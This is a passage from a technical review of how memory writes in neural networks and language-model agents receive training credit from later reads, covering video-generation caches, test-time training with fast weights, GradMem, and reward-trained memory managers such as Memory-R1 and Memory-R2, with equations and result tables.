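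Wu and colleagues showed that a reader can adapt quickly. They fine-tuned a billion-parameter model that had trained without memory to use 65,000 tokens of detached memory. After 20,000 steps, or 4% of its original training, it had closed 85% of the gap to a model trained with memory from the start. Fine-tuning could still change the writer through attention within the current block, but no gradient reached it through retrieval.

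### Controlled comparisons from 2026

Recent long-context language models still use this division. The model in *Training-Inference Consistent Segmented Execution for Long-Context LLMs* carries the last keys and values of each segment into the next and passes gradients through them, but it passes no gradients through the older ones it retrieves from a growing pool. Extending the gradient through the carried keys and values from one segment to two changed the average score on a set of long-text tasks only from 24.17 to 24.07. That comparison doesn't show what gradients into the pool would do.

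The cleanest tests of gradients into a cache come from video generation. The models in these tests generate a video in short segments, denoising each one in a few steps. After finishing a segment, the model runs once more to write that segment's keys and values to a cache, and later segments can use only what is cached. In a common training method called Self Forcing, the gradient stops at this cache.

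In *Self Gradient Forcing*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained matched pairs of models that differed only in whether gradients from losses on later segments could reach the cache writes. Their method first generates a clip without gradients, then recomputes the cache and one denoising step with gradients. It treats the generated images as constants, so a later loss can change how the model encodes a segment for the cache but not the images in that segment.

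All models were trained on five-second clips. The pairs performed about equally on five-second videos, but the models with the gradient did better on most measures at one and four minutes. In one-minute videos generated frame by frame, subject consistency rose with the gradient from 0.928 to 0.971 for one starting model and from about 0.975 to 0.983 for two others. Human raters preferred the models with the gradient in all ten comparisons. Measured motion fell in five of the six frame-by-frame comparisons. Zhuang and colleagues attribute some of this drop to fewer scene jumps and distorted objects, which also count as motion.

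Li and Zhu (2026), in *dKV Forcing*, found that the gradient from later reads conflicts with the gradient from the model's current work. Both act on the same weights, because the network that generates a segment also writes it to the cache. In a model trained with Zhuang and colleagues' method, the two gradients were about equally large and pointed slightly against each other, with a cosine between $-0.08$ and $-0.14$. Li and Zhu therefore gave the write its own weights, either as a second copy of the network or as a small addition that is active only during writing. They trained each version three times and averaged the scores for one-minute videos:

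| Weights that later reads can train | Visual appeal | Motion | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 76.5 | 78.7 |
| The shared network | 56.2 | 38.5 | 78.0 |
| A separate writer network | 64.9 | 26.0 | 80.2 |
| The shared network and a small writer-only addition | 62.8 | 21.8 | 79.1 |
| The same, with the addition switched off at random for about half of the clips generated in training | 59.8 | 71.4 | 81.2 |

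Allowing gradients to flow with shared weights made the videos look better but did not raise overall quality. Separate weights improved their appearance further. Model size can't explain most of this improvement, because the addition has only 0.9% as many parameters as the network. The motion scores are less reliable, with a standard deviation of 34.5 between runs in the last row.

This conflict may be one reason language models do well with detached memories. In the Memorizing Transformer, the same weights write for both nearby and distant reads, so credit from distant reads might improve those reads but worsen nearby ones. Nobody has tested this by giving a text retrieval store its own writer in the same way.

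Li and Zhu also revised the usual account of how much memory and time this gradient requires. When Zhuang and colleagues let gradients flow through the cache, training ran out of memory, which they blamed on having to keep the full history of every write. Li and Zhu traced the failure to a standard memory-saving method that recomputes activations during the backward pass and so writes to the cache again. After they fixed this, the gradient made each update of the generator only 7% slower. This makes gradients practical for a cache that fits within one training example, but not for a store with entries from hundreds of earlier training steps, because the program would have to compute all of those entries again.

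## Memories written by gradient descent while the model runs

A language model can store a document by training on it while reading it, a method called *test-time training*. The model predicts each next word, measures the error and takes a small gradient step on some of its weights. These *fast weights* are the memory. Each gradient step writes to them, and the model reads from them when it uses them to make its next prediction. The remaining weights are called *slow weights*.

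The *inner loop* changes the fast weights within a sequence. The *outer loop* runs only during training, across many sequences, and adjusts the slow weights and the fast weights' starting values. *Universal Test-Time Training* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the inner loss as determining each write and the outer loss as training the model to make writes that help later reads. A single inner step only lowers an error on text the model already has, so it helps later only because of the outer loop or by chance.

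### Differentiating through a write

Suppose the memory cell from the first section writes by gradient descent. The store now holds a number $W$, which starts at $W_0 = 0$. The controller turns its input $x = 2$ into a target $v = wx$, so the target is 2 when $w = 1$. The inner loss is $(W - v)^2/2$, and one gradient step with a step size of 0.5 gives

$$W_1 = W_0 - 0.5\,(W_0 - v) = 1.$$

The inner loss falls from 2 to 0.5. But the later read needs a 6, and the later loss is $(1-6)^2/2 = 12.5$.

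$W_1$ is a smooth function of $w$, so the outer loop can differentiate the later loss through the step. The gradient is $-5 \times 0.5 \times 2 = -5$, and gradient descent raises $w$ until it reaches 6. The target is then 12, and the write moves halfway from 0 to 12, landing on 6. The later loss is zero, but the inner loss after the write is 18, much higher than before training. The outer loop minimizes only the later loss, so it can converge to a target that the write doesn't reach.

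With many fast weights and many writes, the update rule and its derivative are

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1}), \qquad \frac{\partial W_t}{\partial W_{t-1}} = I - \eta\,\nabla^2 \ell_t(W_{t-1}),$$

where $\eta$ is the inner step size, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\nabla^2$ stands for the matrix of second derivatives. In the cell, the second expression equals $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. Each further write halves the old content and also the credit for it, like the half-erasures in the Neural Turing Machine.

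Second derivatives take a lot of computation, so some programs treat the inner gradient as a constant. In the cell, $W_0$ then receives a gradient of $-5$, which has the right sign but is twice the correct value of $-2.5$. The parameter $w$, which determines what the cell writes, receives no gradient. *MemDLM* (2026) uses this *first-order approximation* in a language model that fills in masked words. Its outer loss trains the base model to predict with the written memory, but no gradient passes through the write. *LARC* (2026), which attaches small trainable factors to a frozen model, takes two inner steps, computes the outer gradient at the resulting weights and applies it to the starting weights.

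### End-to-End Test-Time Training

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, compared two outer objectives for the same kind of write. Let $\ell_t(W)$ be the error in predicting token $t$ with fast weights $W$. The model takes a gradient step on this error after each prediction, and the outer loop minimizes one of two averages:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(W_0), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{end-to-end}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(W_{t-1}).$$

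The naive objective scores every prediction with the starting weights, as if the model would never change. Most work on *dynamic evaluation*, an older form of test-time training, used this objective. The end-to-end objective instead scores the prediction at step $t$ with $W_{t-1}$, the weights the model has at that point. Since $W_{t-1}$ includes all earlier writes, training credits the first write for its effect on every later prediction in the sequence.

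Tandon and colleagues first tested the two objectives on a tiny transformer without attention layers. This model predicts the next token from the current one alone, so any information from earlier text must come through the fast weights. On sequences of 128 tokens, the naive version did only slightly better than the same model with no memory, while the end-to-end version came close to a transformer with full attention. Both versions have the same architecture and use the same update rule at run time, so the difference comes from their initial weights. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that gradient writes must be trained using later losses, though the models have only two blocks.

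The full-size model takes one gradient step per 1,000 tokens, because single-token steps are slow and unstable. It covers recent text with *sliding-window attention* that reaches back 8,000 tokens. Only the feedforward layers in the last quarter of the network's blocks change during reading, and each of those blocks also has a second, fixed feedforward layer to protect what the model learned in pretraining. The model makes about 128 writes while reading a text of 128,000 tokens. The outer loop backpropagates through the whole sequence of writes, which avoids truncation bias but makes training 3.4 times slower than full attention at a length of 8,000 tokens.

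Earlier work had used a different inner loss, *key-value binding*. Each layer has its own small memory, and the inner loss trains that memory to return a token's value when given its key, much as the cell above moves its store toward a target. Tandon and colleagues changed this design into theirs step by step, using models with 760 million parameters:

| Model | Loss at 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Sliding-window attention, no test-time training | 2.827 |
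| Key-value binding | 2.818 |
| Key-value binding, simplified read | 2.819 |
| Next-token loss, small memories in all layers | 2.806 |
| Full method | 2.805 |

Nearly all of the improvement over key-value binding comes from switching the inner loss to next-token prediction. Both designs use the same outer loop, which also trains the keys and values, so the table doesn't measure how much it helps to give memory writes credit for their later use. It also provides little evidence about long memory, because the attention window already covers the whole text.

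Two well-known memory designs belong to the key-value family. Titans, by Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, gives each layer a small network as its memory and adds momentum and decay to the gradient step. *Nested Learning* (2025) treats learning as optimization on several levels, with an outer level setting the parameters of an inner one, and uses memory layers that update at different rates. In both, an outer loss can train the writes to be useful later, but the inner loss depends only on the current keys and values.

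### Better predictions without better recall

Tandon and colleagues compared models with 3 billion parameters, trained on 164 billion tokens, at context lengths of up to 128,000 tokens. Their method had a lower loss than full attention by the same margin at every length, while key-value binding and two other recurrent designs fell behind as the text got longer. At 128,000 tokens, their method processed the input 2.7 times faster than full attention.

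That advantage comes mostly from tokens early in the text. It is already there in the first 1,000 tokens, before the model has written anything, so much of it has nothing to do with memory. Tandon and colleagues suggest that it arises because the starting weights only have to suit the current text, since later writes will adapt them, whereas a fixed model's weights have to suit every position at once. The evidence for memory is that the model keeps up with full attention late in a long text, where sliding-window attention alone does not.

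The same models did badly when they had to retrieve an exact string hidden in a long text. These are the fractions of correct answers on the easiest version of the test:

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Sliding-window attention | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Key-value binding | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
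| End-to-end test-time training | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

If the string is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that it falls inside an 8,000-token window is 0.50, 0.25, 0.13 and 0.06 at the four longer lengths. The end-to-end model's scores almost exactly match these values, so its fast weights seem to have contributed nothing to recall. Tandon and colleagues explain that the model compresses its context and leaves out details that look irrelevant. The outer loss fits this explanation. Every write could receive credit from predictions up to 128,000 tokens later, but predicting the text of ordinary books rarely requires reproducing a random string from a hundred pages earlier.

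In *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, Kim and Kothari (2026) changed the later loss instead of the memory. They generated text from simulated worlds in which, for example, a key moves from a pantry to a bedroom. After at least 4,096 tokens and 16 further changes to the world, they asked the model where the key was and added the error in its answer to the usual next-token loss. The gradient of this error reaches the original write and every update that could have erased it. The program asks each question on a side branch and then discards the branch, so the answers never enter the main text.

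One of their models was LaCT, the key-value design that Tandon and colleagues started from. On BABILong, a set of questions about facts scattered through long distracting text, LaCT scored 21.48% before the extra training, 25.60% after training on the event text alone, and 31.08% after training that included the delayed questions. A second model, DeltaNet, gained only 1.32 points from the questions, which could be chance. Kim and Kothari acknowledge that the gain may come partly from practice at answering questions. Asking the same questions immediately after each event would test this.

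### GradMem

In the full-size model of Tandon and colleagues, attention can still see recent text, which makes it hard to tell what the memory contributes. Kuratov, Kairov and colleagues (2026), in *GradMem*, remove the text entirely. Their store is a handful of vectors that the model receives in front of its input, as if they were extra words. To write a context $C$ with tokens $c_1, c_2, \dots$, the program starts from a learned memory $M_0$ and takes a few gradient steps on the error in reconstructing the context:

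$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{write}}(M) = -\sum_i \log p(c_i \mid M, c_{<i}), \qquad M_{k+1} = M_k - \alpha\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{write}}(M_k).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $c_{<i}$ is the tokens before $c_i$. The program then deletes the context, and the model answers a question from the memory alone. The write doesn't depend on the question. During training, the error in the answer backpropagates through all the gradient steps into the starting memory and the model's weights. When the trained model is in use, the gradient steps change only the memory.

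The main test uses lists of two-character keys with two-character values, and the question asks for the value of one key. Kuratov and colleagues compared GradMem with a Recurrent Memory Transformer that has the same network and the same eight memory vectors, but writes by running the network forward. The percentages of correct answers were:

| How the model writes | 8 pairs | 16 pairs | 32 pairs | 64 pairs | 96 pairs |
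|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | 100.0 | 45.5 | 44.3 | 19.3 | 12.9 |
| One gradient step | 99.7 | 96.3 | 86.9 | 58.6 | 32.6 |
| Five gradient steps | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 88.4 |
| One gradient step, trained without second derivatives | 12.9 | 3.0 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Two gradient steps, trained without second derivatives | 46.7 | 4.2 | n/a | n/a | n/a |

Rereading the list did not reliably help the forward writer, which scored 37.0% on 32 pairs after five passes. Each forward pass replaces the old memory with a new one, while each gradient step corrects the memory's remaining errors. Both writers received credit from the later answer during training, so the first three rows differ in how the memory is written, not in whether the writers received credit.

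The last two rows do test credit, because they remove only the gradient through the write steps. The program still wrote by gradient descent, and the answer still trained the starting memory and the way the model read. With one write step, accuracy on eight pairs fell from 99.7% to 12.9%, so reducing the reconstruction error was far from enough to make the memory useful.

GradMem's reconstructions also suggest that the answer loss shaped what it stores. The write loss treats keys and values equally, but the trained model reconstructed values better than keys, and the answers to the questions are always values.

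GradMem's advantage is smaller on natural language. With more write steps, it answered 54.9% of questions about single sentences, compared with 42.6% for the forward writer. The two did equally well at predicting the second half of a passage from a memory of the first half. They were also close on simple stories, except that GradMem did worse on the type with the most facts to combine.

Cai and colleagues also tested removing part of the gradient in a language model whose layers all read and write one shared set of fast weights. Performance fell when they stopped the gradient from each layer's reads to the other layers' writes, even though they left the forward computation unchanged, so every layer could still read what the others had written.

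### Choosing the target by hand

The target of a write can also make it more useful later, whether or not a later loss trains it. Zhao and Jones (2026), in *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, built a store of 262,144 slots, of which each token reads eight. After every 512 tokens, the program takes a gradient step that moves the contents of those slots toward a target. The obvious target for token $t$ is a vector $v_t$ computed from the same token. Zhao and Jones use the next token's vector instead:

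$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mem}} = \sum_t \frac{g_t}{2}\,\lVert v_{t+1} - \hat v_t \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat v_t$ is what the memory returned for token $t$, and the gate $g_t$ measures how much the model relied on it. If "Llion" came before "Jones" in a document, the memory learns to return something about "Jones" the next time it receives "Llion".

Zhao and Jones removed or changed seven features of the design one at a time, and replacing the next-token target with one based on the current token did the most harm. Even with the next-token target, the inner loss is computed on text the model has already read, so the write relies on the designers' guess that whatever followed a word last time will be useful when the word returns. Zhao and Jones do not specify whether the language-modeling loss also trains the write through the gradient step, so the ablation is evidence about the choice of target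 but not about credit assignment.

The memory could hold exact details. After training on sequences of 4,000 tokens, models with this memory retrieved six-digit numbers from texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Accuracy was often below 10% after one reading, but a second reading raised it above 50% and further readings raised it above 70%. Models that also had full attention learned not to use the memory, much like the recurrent controllers in the Dynamic Neural Turing Machine. Limiting attention to 512 tokens for most of training made them use it more.

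### Reward as the outer loss

The outer loss can also come from reward. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a memory that is updated at every time step by gradient descent on a key-value loss. The agent plays several episodes of the same unfamiliar task in a row. Its fast weights reset between episodes, but a summary of each episode remains available. A policy gradient trains the agent's choice of actions, and backpropagation carries its gradient through the memory, with no stop-gradient, to the slow weights that shape each write. The Differentiable Neural Computer combined a policy gradient with backpropagation through memory in the same way on its block puzzle.

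The program credits a write from an earlier episode by recomputing the whole history with the current slow weights and differentiating through it. A reward in the fifth episode can thus change how the agent writes in the first, as long as the summary carries some of that writing forward. Turning off the gradient writes during testing caused a large drop in performance in a maze where the agent is rewarded only at the goal. It made little difference in robot tasks where the agent can see the goal from the start. The writes mattered again when Najar and colleagues hid the goal in another robot task.

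### Gradient steps after training ends

After training, the outer loop stops but the inner loop continues. Tandon and colleagues' end-to-end model also trains on its own output, taking a gradient step after every 1,000 tokens it generates. Najar and colleagues freeze all slow weights before testing, but the memory keeps updating. Both systems compute gradients throughout deployment, but later success or failure doesn't change how the model writes to memory.

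In the trained cell, the controller sets a target of 12 and the write moves the store to 6. Suppose the right answer changes to 10 after deployment. The cell still writes 6, so the later loss is 8 every time. The inner loss still falls from 72 to 18 with each write, as it did when 6 was the right answer, so the running system has no signal of the error. If the outer loop were still active, it would raise $w$ to 10 and the store would reach the new answer.

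You therefore can't tell from a deployed model's update rule whether training credited its writes for later use. The naive and end-to-end versions in the toy experiment run the same rule, but only the end-to-end version learned to write for later predictions. An inner loss that concerns only the present doesn't prove that training was short-sighted either, because an outer loop can undo that restriction. This matters when designers withhold credit for safety.

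Zhao and Jones tested what happens when a memory keeps writing while the slow weights are frozen. They fed their model four million tokens from each of six fields in turn, including law, mathematics and patents, and let only the fast weights change. Predictions improved in each field as the model read it, but the gains often disappeared once it moved on to the next fields, as new writes replaced the earlier ones. Each write reduced the error on the current text, and the rising error on earlier fields could not change how the model wrote.

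## Language-model agents that learn by reward what to write down

A chatbot that serves someone for months can't keep every conversation in its input, so something has to choose what to save. Most such agents save text to a file or a database, and no gradient passes through either. In many of them, a language model with fixed weights makes this choice by following written instructions. Since 2025, several groups have instead used the policy gradient to train the model that chooses, rewarding it for the quality of the answers the agent later gives from its notes.

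### Notes under a prompt

Mem0 and A-MEM, both from 2025, are the usual examples of the untrained approach. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (Fei, Kang et al., 2026) describes Mem0 as extracting facts step by step and consolidating them with what it has already stored. A-MEM keeps linked notes, whose attributes and connections change as new information arrives. If the language model behind such a system doesn't save a user's allergy, and a month later the chatbot recommends the wrong restaurant, the mistake doesn't change the model's weights, so the model is just as likely to omit the next user's allergy.

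A prompted model can still write for a later reader, because its general training included much text written for readers and the prompt can describe the reader. *Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt telling the model that another memory system will use its facts and that each fact must make sense when retrieved alone. A model that follows this prompt writes "John" instead of "he". The prompt is based on the designers' guess about what would help a later read, and the results of later reads are not used to correct that guess.

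The guess can be wrong even in easy cases. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simplified example from a real dialogue, in which a user adopts a dog named Buddy and later a second dog named Scout. The untrained model takes the second statement to contradict the first, so it deletes the entry for Buddy and adds one for Scout. The store then no longer shows how many dogs the user has.

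### Operations as sampled actions

Memory-R1 trains the model that manages the store. For each new fact, the manager receives the fact and related entries and samples one of four operations: add an entry, update one, delete one, or do nothing. It also writes the new text. The program applies the operation, and a second model with frozen weights answers a question from the updated store. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. The RL-NTM also sampled its head moves, but in Memory-R1 a single choice includes the full wording of an entry.

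Memory-R1 did best with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which most later memory systems also use. The program samples several attempts from the same starting point and compares each one's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group. The resulting *advantage* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)},$$

and training makes the choices in attempt $i$ more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The group's mean serves as the baseline, so the program doesn't have to train a second network to predict rewards.

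In standard GRPO, everything the model writes in a rollout gets the same advantage. Suppose four rollouts of a whole conversation earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.224, so the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the model made thirty memory writes in the best rollout, all thirty get an advantage of 1.34, including any that no answer used. Even the good writes in the worst rollout get −1.34. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

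Memory-R1 avoids this sharing by scoring one operation at a time, from a common store. But this also makes its credit horizon very short. The reward depends on the store right after the operation, so it can't reflect whether later operations build on the entry or erase it.

Wang, Takanobu and colleagues (2025), in *Mem-α*, reward the whole sequence of writes instead. Their agent reads a long input in chunks, and after each chunk it can insert, update or delete entries. When it has read everything, a fixed search program picks entries from the final store and a frozen model answers questions from them. The reward for the agent's action on chunk $t$ is

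$$r_t = r_{\text{answers}} + r_{\text{format},t} + \beta\,r_{\text{compression}} + \gamma\,r_{\text{content},t}.$$

All actions in the sequence share the rewards for correct answers and for a compact final store. An entry from the third chunk can therefore receive credit for an answer given after the thirtieth, but it receives the same credit as every other write in the sequence. The other two reward terms are computed separately for each action. They are the fraction of its operations that ran without error and the fraction that another language model judged to be valid. These terms distinguish one write from another, but they don't depend on any later read. Wang and colleagues trained the agent on inputs of up to 30,000 tokens and found that it still worked on inputs of more than 400,000.

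The results for Memory-R1 show how much a writer can improve without any reward. Yan and colleagues tested it on LoCoMo, a set of conversations of about 600 turns spread over many sessions, with questions about their content. F1 measures the overlap in words between an answer and the reference answer:

| Method | F1, Llama 3.1 8B | F1, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, prompted only | 30.4 | 30.6 |
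| Imitation of examples from GPT-5 | 42.8 | 39.5 |
| Reward, with a trained baseline network | 41.1 | 41.7 |
| Reward, with GRPO | 45.0 | 43.1 |

Imitating GPT-5 accounts for 12.4 of the 14.6 points that Memory-R1 gains over Mem0 with Llama, and for 8.9 of the 12.5 points with Qwen. Imitation teaches a model to write notes the way GPT-5 does, and those notes already suit the model that later reads them fairly well. Training by reward added the remaining 2.2 points with Llama and 3.6 with Qwen. Some of that may come from better reading of the notes, since Memory-R1 also trains the model that answers.

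### Rollouts whose stores have diverged

Memory-R2, by several of the same researchers, assigns credit across up to 32 sessions of a conversation. A single model with 7 billion parameters serves as both the extractor, which lists the facts in each part of a session, and the manager, which decides whether to insert, update or delete entries.

Yan and colleagues object that GRPO compares rollouts as if they had faced the same situation, although an agent's earlier writes are part of the situation it faces later. Suppose rollout A saves the note about Buddy in session 1 and rollout B doesn't. In session 9, both save the same note about Scout. The agent then answers a question about the number of dogs correctly in A and incorrectly in B. GRPO makes the Scout note more likely in A's situation and less likely in B's, although the two rollouts differ only in what they saved in session 1.

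Their method combines two rewards. The global reward looks at the store $M_T^{(i)}$ that rollout $i$ has after the last session, $T$:

$$r^{\text{global}}_{t,i} = \mathrm{QA}\bigl(M_T^{(i)}, Q_t\bigr) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Comp}\bigl(M_T^{(i)}, T\bigr).$$

Here $Q_t$ is the set of questions whose evidence comes from session $t$, and QA is the average F1 of the answers. The last term penalizes a store that grows beyond a fixed fraction of the conversation's length, much like the write penalty in the first section's memory cell. The program compares 16 rollouts for each session separately. The state of the store 31 sessions later can thus raise or lower the reward for a write in session 1.

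Sorting questions by the session that contains their evidence keeps each session's writes from being rewarded or penalized for other sessions' results. It can also penalize the wrong writes. If the manager deletes the Buddy note from session 1 during session 20, questions about session 1 fail and the low reward goes to session 1's writes, which were fine, while the deletion is scored on questions about session 20.

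The local reward makes the comparison fairer. After the full rollouts, the program selects each session with a probability of one half. It restores the store that one of the rollouts had just before that session and runs the session four more times from there. It then asks the questions about that session at once:

$$r^{\text{local}}_{t,j} = \mathrm{QA}\bigl(M_t^{(j)}, Q_t\bigr) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Comp}\bigl(M_t^{(j)}, t\bigr).$$

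If the Buddy note is missing, it is missing from all four reruns, and what remains in the comparison comes from the session's own writes.

But the local reward's credit horizon is a single session, while the global reward's is the whole conversation. The local reward therefore can't favor a note whose wording will survive later updates, or penalize one that will interfere with later searches. This probably does little harm for most personal facts in a conversation, because they are useful both right away and later.

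The horizon of the global reward grows during training. The model first trains on conversations cut to 8 sessions, then on 16, then on 32, each time starting from the best version of the previous stage. To measure what each part contributes, Yan and colleagues used a fixed reader, the 120-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS, and also counted how much of the evidence that the questions required was missing from the store:

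| Version | F1 | Evidence missing |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 49.7 | 6.7% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 46.6 | 10.2% |
| No curriculum | 24.1 | 46.5% |
| Only the manager trained | 45.3 | 16.1% |
| Only the extractor trained | 28.3 | 56.5% |

Replacing the full method with ordinary GRPO lowers the score by three points, well above the full method's standard deviation of 0.6 over three runs. But the reruns also supply extra samples, and Yan and colleagues don't say whether ordinary GRPO had as many.

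The curriculum matters far more. With the same computation, training on 32 sessions from the start reached an F1 of 47 on the validation conversation and then fell to 27, while the missing evidence rose above 70%. Each session starts with the store left by the earlier ones, so bad early writes harm the sessions that follow. A reward spanning the whole conversation was not enough on its own to teach the model to write well.

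Before training, the same reader scored 30.6 with this writer. Training the extractor alone therefore gained nothing, while training the manager alone gained almost 15 points. Leaving the manager untrained thus hurt the score more, although Yan and colleagues conclude that extraction suffers more when left untrained.

The rise from 30.6 to 49.7 with an unchanged reader is the best evidence in the paper that reward can teach a model what to write. Training used only two conversations with 328 questions. With a trained 7-billion-parameter reader in place of GPT-OSS, Memory-R2 reached 50.6, compared with 43.1 for Memory-R1. The Memory-R1 figure comes from the earlier paper, which tested on a different selection of conversations, so the size of the gap is approximate.

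### Deleting an entry to see what it was worth

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Memory-PRM*, estimate how quickly a shared reward loses its usefulness as the number of writes grows. Suppose the reward is a sum of $K$ contributions $c_i$, one for each memory operation, and that these are uncorrelated and all have the same variance $\sigma^2$. The standard deviation of the sum is $\sigma\sqrt{K}$, so the signal for a single operation, relative to the noise, is

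$$\frac{|\mathbb{E}[c_i]|}{\sigma\sqrt{K}} \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}.$$

Each session had about 37 operations, most of them decisions to save nothing. The signal for each operation is therefore about a sixth of what it would be alone, and learning its value takes about 37 times as many samples. This is a rough estimate, because real contributions don't simply add up. For example, if two entries hold the same fact, either one adds nothing as long as the other is there.

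To find out which entries mattered, Jia and colleagues delete them. Eight rollouts start from the same store and work through one session. A fixed model then takes a quiz on each resulting store and has to list the entries it used for each answer. For suitable questions, the program removes the entry that the answer relied on, searches the store again and has the model answer again. Entries earn credit as follows:

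| Result | Credit |
|---|---|
| Retrieved for a correct answer, but not used | 0.3 |
| Used for a correct answer that stays correct without it | 0.6 |
| Used for a correct answer that becomes wrong without it | 1.0 |
| Used for a wrong answer that becomes correct without it | −1.0 |

The operations that created or extended the entry inherit its credit.

Ordinary questions work poorly for this test because several conversation turns often contain the same fact. When Jia and colleagues removed the turn that held the evidence for a LoCoMo question, the answer was wrong only 5.2% of the time. They therefore generated their own questions and kept one only if the model failed it without the conversation, answered it correctly from one particular turn, and failed it with everything except that turn. Removing the turn then produced a wrong answer 98.7% of the time. The rate was lower, at 68%, when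 they removed the matching entry from the agent's store, mostly because the store held the fact more than once.

They also deleted whole groups of entries from one store. Three quarters of the entries had never come up in a search, and deleting them all changed accuracy by only 0.1 points. Another 18% had come up but had not been used, and deleting those lowered accuracy by 1.9 points. The remaining 7% had supported answers, and deleting them lowered accuracy by 12.4 points. Standard GRPO would have assigned the same advantage to the writes that created all three groups.

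On 975 questions from five LoCoMo conversations that they had kept out of training, accuracy rose with the detail of the credit:

| Training of the writer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.6% |
| Imitation | 62.5% |
| Imitation, then reward for the quiz score | 63.4% |
| The same, with credit for retrieved and used entries | 70.2% |
| The same, with deletion tests | 77.5% |

Adding the quiz score alone improved on imitation by less than one point. Mem0, running on the commercial model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reached 69.7% without training. The fourth row also adds a small network that predicts an operation's value at the moment of writing, so its gain has two possible causes. The last step adds only the results of the deletion tests, which makes it a cleaner comparison. When Jia and colleagues instead gave the top credit to entries chosen at random from those that answers had used, accuracy was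 70.5%, so the gain depends on identifying the right entry.

The trained agent also merged facts about one topic into a single entry with several versions. Its entries had 6.1 versions on average, compared with 1.4 for the system it had first imitated, and the number of entries fell from 412 to 198. The search compares a question with every version, so one entry can match several questions, and searches succeeded more often.

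This agent cannot delete entries, and the program keeps a copy of every turn of the conversation, so it learns how to index its past rather than what to forget. Each rollout also covers only one session, so when a quiz after session 12 draws on an entry from session 3, only the operations of session 12 can receive credit.

The agent trained on LoCoMo learned to write entries that suited that benchmark's questions. It scored 58.4% on LongMemEval, whose questions also cover what the assistant said and which facts later changed. Redesigning the entry types by hand, without further training, raised the score to 71.2%, and training on LongMemEval itself gave 79.0%.

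Other systems try to identify useful writes without deleting entries. *Mem-T* (2026) credits an operation if its entry was on the path to a successful answer, then trains the writer to imitate selected operations. This method credits duplicate entries even when the answer would be the same without one of them. In Jia and colleagues' calibration, about a third of the entries used in answers made no difference when deleted.

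*MemPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores a memory as soon as the agent writes it. The agent has no external store. At every step it rewrites a summary and carries forward only that summary and the latest step. The correct answer is known during training, so the score is the probability the model assigns to that answer given the summary, minus the probability it assigned given the earlier steps. The summary's tokens receive this score as an extra advantage on top of the one shared across the rollout. The score may undervalue a summary that records where to search next but doesn't yet make the answer more likely.

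### A writer trained against a fixed reader

When the model that writes to memory and the model that reads from it are trained together, answers can improve because the reader gets better, even if the stored memory stays poor. Fei and colleagues at Tencent therefore trained only the writer. They froze the model that answers the questions and the model that grades the answers, so the reward can improve only if the stored memory does. They trained the writer inside three existing memory systems, including Mem0, by replacing each system's general-purpose model with their own.

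The writer first learns from a larger model, which scores the text that the writer produces word by word. Reward comes second. The program divides a series of conversations into chunks of about ten turns and processes up to five chunks in one window. Eight rollouts start from the same store and write all the chunks, and only then do the questions begin. The score for chunk $t$ is

$$s_t = p_t + 2\,o_t - 0.3\,g_t.$$

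The first term, $p_t$, is the average score on questions about facts that were new in chunk $t$. Some of these questions are traps that check whether the writer saved greetings or empty praise. The second, $o_t$, measures how much of the evidence from chunk $t$ appeared in answers to questions that combine several chunks. The third, $g_t$, penalizes growth of the store.

The program computes advantages for each chunk instead of each rollout. Suppose four rollouts of two chunks earn these scores:

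| Rollout | Chunk 1 | Chunk 2 | Total | Advantage, chunk 1 | Advantage, chunk 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −1.34 | +1.34 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.45 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | +0.45 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | +1.34 | −1.34 |

With one score per rollout, all four would tie and the model would learn nothing from the group. Scoring by chunk makes both D's first set of writes and A's second set more likely. But the objection from Memory-R2 still applies to the second chunk, because the four rollouts have different memory stores by then.

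At the end of a window, the program keeps the store with the highest total score and starts the next window from it. Credit does not pass between windows, and Fei and colleagues acknowledge that an error inherited from an earlier window can't be corrected retroactively. As with truncated backpropagation, a write's position in the window also matters. In a full window, the first chunk's entries must remain in the store through four more chunks of writing before the questions come, while the last chunk's entries are tested immediately.

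Over six benchmarks and four memory systems, the trained writer averaged 55.5, compared with 54.6 for the much more general Claude Opus 5 and 47.7 for its starting model before either stage of training. It tied with Opus in two of the systems, where it led by 0.02 points or less. It led by 2.9 points in EverMemOS, the only system it had not trained with, so it had learned more than the formats of particular systems. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the reward from later answers, because Fei and colleagues ran no ablations and the 7.8-point gain over the starting model includes everything the writer learned from the larger model.

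### Returns stored in the memory
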